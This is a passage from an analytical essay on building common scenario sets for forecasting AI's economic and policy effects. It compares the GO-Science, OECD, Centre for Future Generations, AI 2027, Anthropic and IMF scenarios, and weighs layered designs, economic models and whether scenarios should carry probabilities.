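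The sample is a bigger concern, because only about 3 percent of the experts invited finished the survey, and Karger and colleagues accept that they may have missed people with the most extreme views. Cunningham was explaining why published forecasts range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth, and a survey in which every group's median stays below 6 percent can't fully explain that range. It seems likely that the most extreme published forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about AI and partly in their economics, while mainstream economists disagree mainly about the economics.

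This result supports the comparability argument. The common scenarios separated two explanations that an ordinary collection of forecasts mixes together, as their supporters promise. They also produced an answer that an informed observer had not expected. But most of the disagreement remained, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that common scenarios will bring results closer together.

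Reusing the scenarios also made it easier to compare answers across surveys. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a separate panel of experts about the same scenarios. This panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the original respondents did, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Both surveys came from the same organisation, however, so they provide little evidence about whether independent teams would adopt each other's scenarios.

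The two trials used different scenarios, which makes their results hard to compare. The Boston participants described unemployment of up to 40 percent by 2030 in their most advanced scenario, while the economists in the survey expected 6 percent in theirs. Some of the gap may come from what AI can do in each scenario. The Boston scenario had machines that could replace people in nearly all jobs, while the survey's rapid scenario limited AI to "most" tasks and included a warning about slow adoption. Some may also come from the difference between writing a story and giving a median forecast, or from who took part. If the organisers had used the same scenario, they could have ruled out at least one of these explanations.

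### What shared stories do to judgement

Experiments suggest that scenarios can change how people reason, although they are meant only to supply assumptions. In one experiment, participants looked at past demand for a product and decided how much of it to make. Those who also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They seem to have concentrated on whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure and discounted the other, so they gave too much weight to what was often a random movement.

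Something similar could easily happen with AI. An analyst who reads a set of scenarios just after an impressive model release may find the rapid-progress scenario convincing, and may lean towards the slow one after a disappointing release. If each team has its own scenarios, these errors should partly cancel out. They are less likely to do so if everyone has the same two or three scenarios in mind when the news arrives.

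How researchers phrase their questions also matters. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) propose that people overestimate how likely an outcome is under a stated condition because naming the outcome brings to mind the parts of the condition that support it. If people are asked how likely mass unemployment is when AI progress is rapid, they will think of the paralegals and clerks whom AI has surpassed before they think of employment law. Karger and colleagues probably avoid this problem because they asked for growth and unemployment figures without suggesting an answer. A later study that asked how likely a named catastrophe is under their rapid scenario might not avoid it.

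In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the anchor may instead have been historical data, which was prominently displayed on the screen where people entered forecasts. The researchers suggest this display as one reason the forecasts stayed so close to past experience. If other teams copied it along with the scenarios, agreement between ten studies would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Some evidence favours shared sets if they contain contrasting futures. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues describe experiments in which people's confidence changed more when they had to give reasons against a favoured belief than when they gave reasons for it. They infer that people may be disinclined to consider evidence against their beliefs unless prompted. A labour economist who expects slow AI progress may never write a scenario with rapid progress, but a shared set of contrasting futures would include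 one.

### Errors in common

Economists already share assumptions about AI without planning to. Acemoglu assumes that employers could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks, a figure from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast uses the same figure from the same study. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast for Europe also uses 23 percent for adoption, along with Acemoglu's 27 percent for savings and nearly the same exposure. In Cunningham's table these look like three separate forecasts, and all three are low. If 23 percent is too small, it biases all three downward.

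Some studies already borrow numbers from others, so a common set would reduce the independence of research less than the objection assumes. A published set would at least make the borrowing visible. It could also make the problem worse, because more people would borrow and an official source would give the numbers more authority than a single study can. Sarma and colleagues already worry that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

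A shared set of scenarios may do as much harm by leaving out a plausible future as by getting one wrong. The three scenarios in the survey describe less, more and much more progress, with thinking and robotics advancing together. According to Karger and colleagues, respondents who departed from the descriptions most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Many of the experts therefore had to add a future that they found natural but the set lacked. They could do that in a survey that took them eight hours on average, but a ministry that copied the three scenarios into a planning exercise might not notice the gap.

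Futures that nobody expects are harder still to include. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, argues that risk assessments should state that surprises may come, and that scenario planning can help people imagine them. This requires scenarios that stretch the imagination, but a committee that has to satisfy labour economists, security analysts and climate modellers may be tempted to remove them.

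### When a forecast changes the future

The stories can also affect AI development. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their example is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips improve steadily, which he called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The American semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on it, and companies came to believe they would fall behind if they did not keep pace.

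That proved useful because investors and governments could plan around the same expectation. Sarma and colleagues think shared AI timelines could likewise help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation. But a government that reads an official scenario of rapid progress might subsidise data centres to avoid losing a race. A scenario should have less of this effect than a forecast, provided readers remember the difference. A set of scenarios that many governments use would also carry more weight than a story from a single think tank.

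These dangers strengthen the RAND team's case for competing models. It wants funders to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex-systems researchers, because forecasters rely on a narrow range of methods. The team also wants decision-makers to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values.

Common scenarios can help with that last aim, as the survey showed. To find out whether economists disagreed about AI or about economics, Karger and colleagues had to hold one fixed. Researchers can therefore keep a variety of methods while giving up some of the variety in their assumptions. A historian and an econometrician who work from the same rapid scenario will still reason differently, and readers will find it easier to see where they disagree.

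### Keeping a study's own scenarios

Researchers can use a shared scenario and still vary their assumptions, because a team could run its study once with the common scenario and again with one of its own. Suppose a labour economist thinks robots will lag well behind chatbots. In the economist's model, employment falls by 7 percent under the common rapid scenario and by 4 percent with slower robots (both figures invented). Other researchers can compare the 7 percent with their own results. They can also see from the 3-point difference how much the pace of robotics matters in this model, which a study with only one scenario would not have shown.

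This seems the best answer to the worry about neglected futures. If several teams keep adding slower robots, the common set probably needs a scenario with them. A set can also start this way. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* announced a report for autumn 2026 in which the Windfall Trust, with Partnership on AI, would refine and expand two futures that workshop participants had already used.

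Running an extra scenario takes little effort when a computer does the work. It takes more when people do, and a team surveying busy experts may have room for only three scenarios. If a journal or ministry expects the shared ones, the team will probably drop its own. Climate researchers can also write their own scenarios of how society might develop, yet many use the shared middle-of-the-road pathway.

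Running both kinds of scenario also does less to prevent shared errors. An economist who changes the assumptions about robots but keeps the common adoption figure will repeat any mistake in that figure. Each team's own scenario should therefore change the assumptions the team has most reason to doubt, and some teams should work without the common set. If those teams' results still agree with everyone else's, that is stronger evidence than agreement among teams that used the same assumptions.

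## How a common set could be structured

A common set could consist of finished stories or of separate layers, like the climate scenarios. With layers, a labour economist who wants to assume slower progress in robotics can change one layer and keep the rest. With a finished story, the economist also has to work out which other parts depend on robots and rewrite them. The existing AI sets are mostly finished stories, although two of the teams behind them started from a list of separate uncertainties.

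### Five worlds from 32 combinations

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) starts with critical uncertainties, factors that are both important and hard to foresee. For its first set of scenarios, published in the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, it chose five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how countries compete or cooperate over it. For each one, GO-Science described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030.

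Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team listed them all and discarded the inconsistent ones, a method called morphological analysis. To find the inconsistencies, it checked each outcome against every other. In an invented example, if the team decided that very limited AI can't go together with people handing nearly everything over to it, that would remove eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in eight ways. The checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

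Outsiders can argue about whether two outcomes conflict, but the vote is harder to check because it depended on who took part and what they found informative. It also eliminated eight futures that had passed the consistency tests. That matters little for a government workshop, but a researcher whose question depends on one of the eight would want to use it. A maintainer could avoid the problem by publishing the whole shortlist along with the chosen five.

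The 2026 edition keeps the method but has six uncertainties. After peer review, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on the uncertainty, a high score means very capable AI, many competing suppliers, systems that stay under control, heavy use, many workers replaced, or countries that agree on common standards.

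| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Capability follows one of three trajectories. On the slowest, AI still improves beyond its 2026 level and works like a competent assistant on well-defined tasks. On the middle one, it matches most people at most mental tasks and can finish projects that would take an experienced person a month. On the fastest, it outperforms experts at nearly all mental work.

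The other five uncertainties then distinguish scenarios with the same AI capabilities. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, most employers automate many jobs that can be done remotely, and unemployment reaches recession levels. A minister who compares the two can see that capability alone doesn't determine what happens to workers.

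A researcher can't use these scenarios to tell which of the differences causes the unemployment. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ on all five remaining scales, and so do Slow Burn and Open Frontier. The most capable AI appears only in Take-Off, which also has the worst security and the least cooperation, so anyone using it to study very capable AI is also studying an arms race. Six five-point scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios will leave gaps like these.

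GO-Science concedes one of the gaps. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more use, though law, habit or cost could hold adoption back. No scenario in the set combines high capability with low adoption. This is a serious omission, because the RAND review includes a similar future among the typical expert positions.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank also used morphological analysis, but with more uncertainties and sharper definitions. According to its account of the method, it listed 25 candidate uncertainties and kept nine. It dropped chip shortages, for example, because they matter mainly by slowing AI research, which was already among the nine, and job losses because they mostly follow from what AI can do.

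The nine are yes-or-no questions. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. An international agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, accept binding limits on advanced models. Other questions are whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors and whether anyone can download a powerful model. Readers are more likely to agree on these answers than on whether cooperation deserves a 2 or a 3, but with a threshold, a 2.9-fold speed-up counts the same as none.

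Nine questions with two possible answers each give 512 combinations, too many to consider one by one, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that conflict. There are only 144 possible pairs, and ruling one out removes a quarter of the combinations. For instance, the team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from such automation.

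The centre describes four exclusions, three of them pairs and one a triplet. If they are applied strictly, 210 of the 512 combinations remain. To reduce these to about ten narratives, the team grouped futures that seemed alike and kept the ones it considered most important for policy. This last step relied on judgement, much as GO-Science's vote did.

The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, though not because of inconsistency. It considered these futures plausible but less relevant to policy, and it wanted a small set. That is reasonable for a think tank that wants governments to prepare for danger, but an economist studying the benefits of free models would need such a future. GO-Science's set doesn't include one either, because its one scenario with the top score for distribution scores only 2 for security.

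Another exclusion depends on what counts as a narrow American lead over China. The centre defines it as less than a year in its list of questions, but as at least a year in its explanation of the exclusion. Readers of the stories will hardly notice the discrepancy, but two research teams using different definitions would produce different lists of consistent futures.

The endings come in pairs that share a beginning. In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the ending "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains, and cheap, limited AI becomes an ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a research group breaks the safeguards. A wave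 of cyberattacks follows. A study could use the two endings to compare worlds that were identical until 2027, which isn't possible with GO-Science's five separate worlds.

### Capability on its own

Hobbs and colleagues wrote four narrower scenarios for the OECD, which describe what AI can do in 2030 but leave most of what happens in society unspecified. They score AI on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. They also estimate the longest tasks that AI could finish more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need for them.

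| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Software task length | Problem solving | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like those of 2025, with close human support | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Progress Continues | Able to run long digital projects within limits that people set | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Progress Accelerates | Equal or superior to people at most or all mental work | Over a month | 5 | 4 |

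Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the rest. In one, Digital-Only AI, AI keeps improving at computer-based tasks but robots hardly improve. This is similar to the future missing from the survey by Karger and colleagues. A labour economist could use this variant without rewriting the parts of the scenario about trade or politics.

The trajectories aren't completely separate from society, because the possible causes of each include investment, public caution and government policy. But Hobbs and colleagues say that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption, so their capability descriptions fit this combination, which GO-Science's set lacks. The drawback is that the descriptions don't cover who owns the AI or whether governments cooperate, so a security analyst has to add this.

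The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence about AI's capabilities and risks, includes all four of these trajectories in shortened form, each with a path that could lead there and a historical comparison. Progress Stalls, for example, is compared to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. This is good evidence that one organisation can reuse another's capability-only set. It is weaker evidence that independent teams would adopt one, because the OECD helped to include the scenarios in the report, and because including scenarios in a review is easier than running a study on them.

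The lowest trajectory, Progress Stalls, is already out of date for software. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and the scenario allows for tasks of about four hours in 2030. GO-Science cites a measurement of about 12 hours from February 2026. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Progress could still stall, but it would have to do so from a higher level.

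### One story in detail

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a single story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. After finishing the first ending, "race", they added a more hopeful one, "slowdown", that starts from roughly the same premises.

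*AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, so it is partly a forecast in the form of a scenario. The team later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. Writing out every step exposes questions that a one-page summary would skip. For example, a security analyst can use the detailed story to study who could steal a model and when.

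Narrative detail is less useful in a common set. In a hypothetical story with ten independent events, each 80 percent likely, there is only about an 11 percent chance that all ten happen. Most studies would need just two or three of the events and would have to guess whether the rest mattered. Two endings that both start from very fast AI progress also can't show how a policy would perform if progress were slow.

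The AI Futures Project used a single story again in July 2026, this time to recommend a course of action. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that summarised the work, it also sketches four alternatives: sabotaging China, using part of the American lead for safety work, racing at full speed and halting indefinitely. These differ mainly in what governments do, so they are closer to a set of policy assumptions than to a set of futures.

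### Matching the sets

The scenarios line up fairly well by what AI can do around 2030. The matches in this table are approximate because each team defines its levels differently.

| AI around 2030 | GO-Science | Hobbs and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the level of 2025 | None | Progress Stalls | Plateau, "A bright winter" | None |
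| A good assistant for well-defined tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Progress Slows | Plateau, "Decentralised mayhem" | None |
| Able to run long projects under human direction | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress Continues | Big AI | None |
| As good as experts, or better, at nearly all mental work | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates | Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off | Both endings |

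The GO-Science and OECD scenarios match most closely. Both sets include a middle trajectory in which AI completes projects of about a month while people set the general direction. A labour study based on Progress Continues and a security study based on Augmented Growth would therefore assume similar AI, though only the security study would also include assumptions about trade, standards and trust.

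The teams consulted some of the same people, which makes this agreement less impressive. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was also an outside expert who advised on or reviewed GO-Science's set, and he commented on the centre's scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* commented on the centre's scenarios too. The sets probably reflect some shared blind spots as well as some shared good judgement.

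The matching scenarios differ in how they describe society. Open Frontier and "Decentralised mayhem" both combine moderate AI, powerful free models and frequent cyberattacks. In Open Frontier, China becomes the leading supplier outside the United States and Europe. In "Decentralised mayhem", a dangerous model comes from an American company, and the United States, the European Union and China respond by banning releases of large open models. A study of what such a ban would achieve could start from Open Frontier but not from "Decentralised mayhem", which already includes one.

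The sets differ even more on cooperation. GO-Science's most cooperative scenario, Augmented Growth, stops at the middle trajectory. In the centre's Diplomacy scenario, a rogue AI system frightens governments into working together, and one ending has a global licensing treaty for systems of superhuman ability. Only the centre's set therefore helps a reader consider whether a treaty could manage very capable AI. A maintainer who merged the sets by matching scenario names, such as Take-Off with Take-off, would lose the treaty scenario.

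### An illustration with three layers

A common set could be published as separate parts for researchers to combine in each study. The following design is invented for illustration. Its capability layer is based on the three trajectories that GO-Science and the OECD roughly share.

| Layer | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trajectory | Slow | Continued | Accelerated |
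| Social setting | Cautious: law, cost and distrust limit use | Open: many suppliers and wide use | Concentrated: a few suppliers and wide use |
| Policy assumption | Policies from a fixed date stay in force | Governments license advanced systems before release | Major powers agree limits on the most capable systems |

Three layers with three options each give 27 combinations, but the maintainer would have to write only nine short descriptions, plus notes on combinations that need explaining. Accelerated capability in a cautious society, which GO-Science's set lacks, would be one of the 27.

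A labour economist might assume continued capability and existing policies, and run the study in all three social settings. Any difference between the three results would then come from the setting. A security analyst might assume accelerated capability and the open setting, and vary the policy. Both would be using the common set properly, but their studies would share no combination of capability, policy and setting.

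If two teams each pick three of the 27 combinations at random, there is about a 69 percent chance that they share none. The maintainer should therefore name one combination that every study runs, such as continued capability in the open setting under existing policies. The labour economist has already run that one, and the security analyst needs one extra run. Their results can then be compared on at least one combination, and each still has three runs chosen for the question at hand.

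The layers are not fully independent. Policy is the hardest case, because capability can't keep accelerating if major powers agree to stop training more capable systems. One solution is to define each trajectory as what would happen under existing policies. A study of such an agreement would then start on the accelerated trajectory and move to a slower one from the date of the agreement, just as a carbon tax moves a society to lower emissions. Licensing rules that only delay public release could stay in the policy layer, because they change who can use AI more than what it can do. The maintainer would still need morphological analysis to find other conflicts, but there would be only 27 pairs of options to check, and the judgements would fit on a page or two.

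### What to fix and what to leave open

A shared set shouldn't fix the outcomes its users want to estimate. GO-Science gives every scenario a score for labour displacement, so an economist who uses Transformation Economy to estimate job losses would already be assuming the answer. The centre avoided this by leaving job losses out of its nine questions. But mass unemployment is a useful starting assumption for a security analyst who studies political unrest. The common core could leave out job losses, and labour economists could publish their estimates for each combination for other fields to use.

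Capability needs the most detail, because almost every study depends on it and few users outside AI research can work it out. The core should specify which tasks AI can do, how reliably, at what cost and from what date. Scoring each ability separately, as in the OECD's scenarios, would let someone studying nursing focus on social interaction and physical manipulation, which someone studying cyberattacks could ignore.

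Adoption is harder to assign to a layer. The Boston conference did not specify how widely AI would be adopted, so groups that assumed the same AI capabilities could still imagine different economies. Fixing adoption for everyone would prevent this, but then no one could use the scenarios to study adoption. In the layered design, a health study could take its adoption assumptions from the social setting, while a study of adoption could use only the capability and policy layers.

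Each field would still have to add a good deal to a common set. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted GO-Science's set. It chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and examined what each would mean for patients, staff, the care system and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were credible. Because the department did not have to invent new AI scenarios, it could spend its time on health.

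The health adaptation of GO-Science's scenarios changed the meaning of some shared uncertainties, which would cause trouble if every user of a common set did the same. GO-Science used "Access" to cover who develops the best systems and who can afford them, but the health adaptation used it for whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI widely. If the education ministry redefined the term differently, the two ministries could report results for the same scenario and mean different things. It would be safer to keep the shared definitions and give new factors new names.

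The department also treated very capable AI as certain and dropped both slow scenarios. It reasoned that the important question for health was how to use advanced AI, since it would exist anyway. But a hospital plan that relies on AI to shorten waiting lists could fail because the AI is less capable than expected, and none of the three remaining scenarios tests that. The one combination that every study has to run wouldn't test it either, unless the maintainer also required a slow case.

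## Whether the scenarios should carry numbers or probabilities

People who want "numbers" in a set of AI scenarios may mean figures within each scenario, such as the share of office work that AI does in 2030, or a probability for the scenario as a whole. A set can have either without the other. The SSPs give population and GDP figures for every society they describe but no probabilities, while Karger and colleagues collected probabilities for three scenarios that they described mostly in words.

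### From capabilities to unemployment

An economist must decide how much work "a competent assistant" does before putting it into a model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get from such a decision to an unemployment rate. It explains the model behind Anthropic's economic scenarios, which cover the United States to 2030.

The model multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by how often people use AI for those tasks. In the substantial scenario, these figures are 30 and 40 percent, so AI takes part in 12 percent of all work. The model assumes that AI affects only cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. These jobs employ 62.4 percent of workers, so 12 percent of all work is about a fifth of cognitive work. AI does three quarters of that fifth alone and helps a worker with the rest,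 so it automates about 14 percent of cognitive work.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
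| Resulting share of cognitive work automated | 3% | 14% | 43% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, which Korinek and colleagues took from a Census Bureau survey of firms and from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at work. The 2030 values are assumptions.

The full model has 44 equations for each simulated month, but a few simple approximations explain most of the results. The productivity gain for the whole economy is roughly

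labour's share of income × tasks affected × rate of use × gain per task.

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The 0.45 is the gain per task expressed as a logarithm, equivalent to 57 percent. GDP rises by more than 3 percent, ending up 8.3 percent higher than without AI, because automation also makes machines and data centres more profitable, so investors build more of them.

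Workers and the owners of capital divide the productivity gain between them:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the cost of renting capital ≈ productivity gain.

Korinek and colleagues assume that capital takes time to arrive, so its rental cost rises by 4.6 percent and the average wage by about 2 percent. If investors could supply any amount of capital at the old price, the whole gain would go to workers, and wages would rise by about 5.5 percent.

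Labour's share of income falls roughly in proportion to the tasks that workers lose. In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent of all tasks and new tasks make up for a quarter of those, so workers lose a little under 7 percent, and their share of income falls from 60 percent to 56 percent.

Unemployment depends on how quickly people find other jobs. Wages in cognitive jobs fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Those workers then look for jobs in other occupations, where their search is 17 percent as effective as in their own occupation in normal times, and 4 percent as effective in the extreme scenario.

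| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

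A scenario without numbers could have predicted that office workers would suffer and electricians would prosper, but probably not that workers as a whole would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, as they do in the extreme scenario. Their share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so the two changes cancel out and all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

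The numbers also make it easier to see what each scenario combines. Only the tasks affected and the gain per task clearly describe what AI can do. The rate of use describes adoption, and the difficulty of changing occupation describes the labour market. The extreme scenario raises all of them together. Korinek and colleagues also modelled a mixture that combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation share, lack of new tasks and slow job search, and assumes that capital is in short supply. GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

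### The same scenario in two models

Economic assumptions can matter as much as the scenario, even within one model. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how readily investors supply capital. The average wage in 2030 ranged from 9.2 percent below its level without AI to 30.1 percent above. Two teams could therefore agree completely about AI and still disagree about whether it raises or lowers the average wage. When the researchers varied how quickly wages for cognitive work adjust, unemployment among cognitive workers ranged from 2.6 to 24.0 percent.

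Results could differ even more between models with different structures, and some models can't easily take the same scenario as an input. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the user decides what AI can do in 2030, whereas *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, calculates it. The *GATE* user sets how much computing power it would take to automate all work, and how far below that level AI starts to take over more tasks. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in computing power automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose machines already do 10 percent of tasks and the two points are four tenfold increases apart (both figures are invented). Each increase then automates another 22.5 percent of tasks. If the points were eight tenfold increases apart, each would automate half as much.

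How soon those increases come depends on investment in chips and research. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. A shared scenario in which AI can do half of all tasks by 2030 would set a date that the model normally calculates from this loop. Users could adjust the investment assumptions until the model produced that date, but two users might choose different assumptions and get different growth. It would be cleaner to disconnect the part that predicts AI progress and enter the scenario's trajectory directly, which the model's separate modules should make possible.

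The results would still be only partly comparable. The version of GATE that Epoch AI published in 2025 doesn't calculate wages or interest rates. In that version, displaced workers either move to other tasks immediately or stop working permanently, so there is no temporary unemployment to compare. "Half of all tasks" would also mean different things in the two models, because GATE ranks every kind of work on one scale of difficulty, while Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics.

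Nobody seems to have given two economic models the same AI scenario and published the comparison. Korinek and colleagues compare their modest scenario with Acemoglu's estimate and their extreme one with GATE and *AI 2027*, and find effects of similar size. This shows only that their model can produce numbers as small or as large as other people's. A proper test would give the models the same assumptions about what AI can do and how much people use it, then measure how far the results differ. Climate researchers have run this kind of test with the SSPs.

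Teams could also turn the same text into different numbers. Korinek and colleagues had to make such a conversion for a survey that asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They decided that all eight together would represent 95 percent of cognitive work. The median respondent expected six of the eight by 2030. On this scale, that is 71 percent of cognitive work, or 44 percent of all tasks, which is close to the extreme scenario. Another team might reasonably decide that the same six tasks represent half of cognitive work, or 31 percent of all tasks, which is about the same as in the substantial scenario. If the maintainer of a common set made this conversion once and published it, users could at least start from the same figure.

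*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which participants shared assumptions but had no common model. In December 2025 the IMF asked about 50 people, in six groups, to suppose that AI would reach the level of human experts within five years and be able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. In one scenario, regulation, public resistance and infrastructure shortages slow AI's spread, while in the other it spreads rapidly with few limits. The groups first discussed what would happen under existing policies and then how governments might respond.

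These discussions covered subjects that Korinek and colleagues leave out, such as migration and banking crises. Participants suggested that if AI spread slowly, displaced workers might move to countries where their old jobs still existed. But the groups could not say whether prices would rise or fall. Higher output and lower household spending after job losses would push prices down, while investment encouraged by higher returns would push them up. The answer depends on the sizes of these effects, which people can't determine in a discussion without figures.

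Numbers could make it easier to describe missing scenarios, as the productivity formula roughly illustrates. With the extreme scenario's capabilities and rate of use, the formula gives a gain of about 14 percent. Changing only the rate of use to that of the modest scenario lowers the gain to 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80, or about 5 percent. This second result describes the future with high capability and low adoption that GO-Science's set lacks.

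A common set should include figures for the few inputs that describe AI itself, defined precisely enough for different models to use. It would still need written descriptions for subjects that nobody can model well and for readers who have no model.

### The case for and against probabilities

Like GO-Science, Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic isn't saying which future is more likely. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities and adoption are growing. But almost all of the economic difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a government that wants to reform unemployment insurance before then has to judge the odds now.

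Forecasters object that readers will supply their own probabilities if the authors don't, and readers can easily find hints to base them on. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the online tool that goes with the paper, reports that around 10 percent of survey respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario. A hurried reader who finds no other percentage beside the scenario could easily mistake this share of people for a probability. The IMF calls its slower scenario "baseline diffusion". Economists normally use "baseline" for what they expect to happen, but this scenario assumes much faster AI progress than the median economic forecast does. Barhoumi and colleagues themselves write that policymakers can't assume any single baseline.

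Climate researchers had the same argument in 2001, after the IPCC published a large set of emissions scenarios and declined to call any of them the most likely. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. According to IPCC (2007), he feared that without probabilities, users would choose scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) answered that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

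Schneider's fear was justified. That same year, one team estimated how much the world would warm by 2100 and gave 35 emissions scenarios equal weight because they came without probabilities. With equal weights, the estimate depends on how many scenarios of each kind somebody happened to write. Ten more high-emission variants would have raised it without any new evidence about emissions. Readers who treated every AI scenario in a set as equally likely would run into the same problem. They would give the fastest future a 20 percent chance in GO-Science's set of five, 25 percent in the OECD's four and 33 percent in Anthropic's three.

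Grübler and other researchers replied that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted and documented well enough to pass review. According to the IPCC summary, its report's lead authors agreed on this unanimously. Social and economic trends late in the century were especially hard to judge. Some analysts went further, according to the IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*. They thought scientists should avoid all subjective probabilities until they had empirical evidence, because science rests on testing and not on personal judgement.

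The reply is weaker for AI scenarios that end in 2030, because forecasters will find out within a few years whether they were right and users can compare the forecasters' records, which nobody could do with forecasts for 2100. But a short horizon doesn't give forecasters relevant experience, and a good record on elections is weak evidence that someone can predict a technology without close precedents. Climate researchers haven't settled the matter either. The EDHEC Climate Institute published *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* in 2025, 24 years after Schneider's article.

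The better argument for probabilities is that planners need to rank risks. In the usual method, which Lempert (2004) calls "predict-then-act", analysts estimate the probability of each possible future, then rank policies by their expected results. He also discusses the method's limitations. One is obvious with AI, since experts don't agree on the probabilities.

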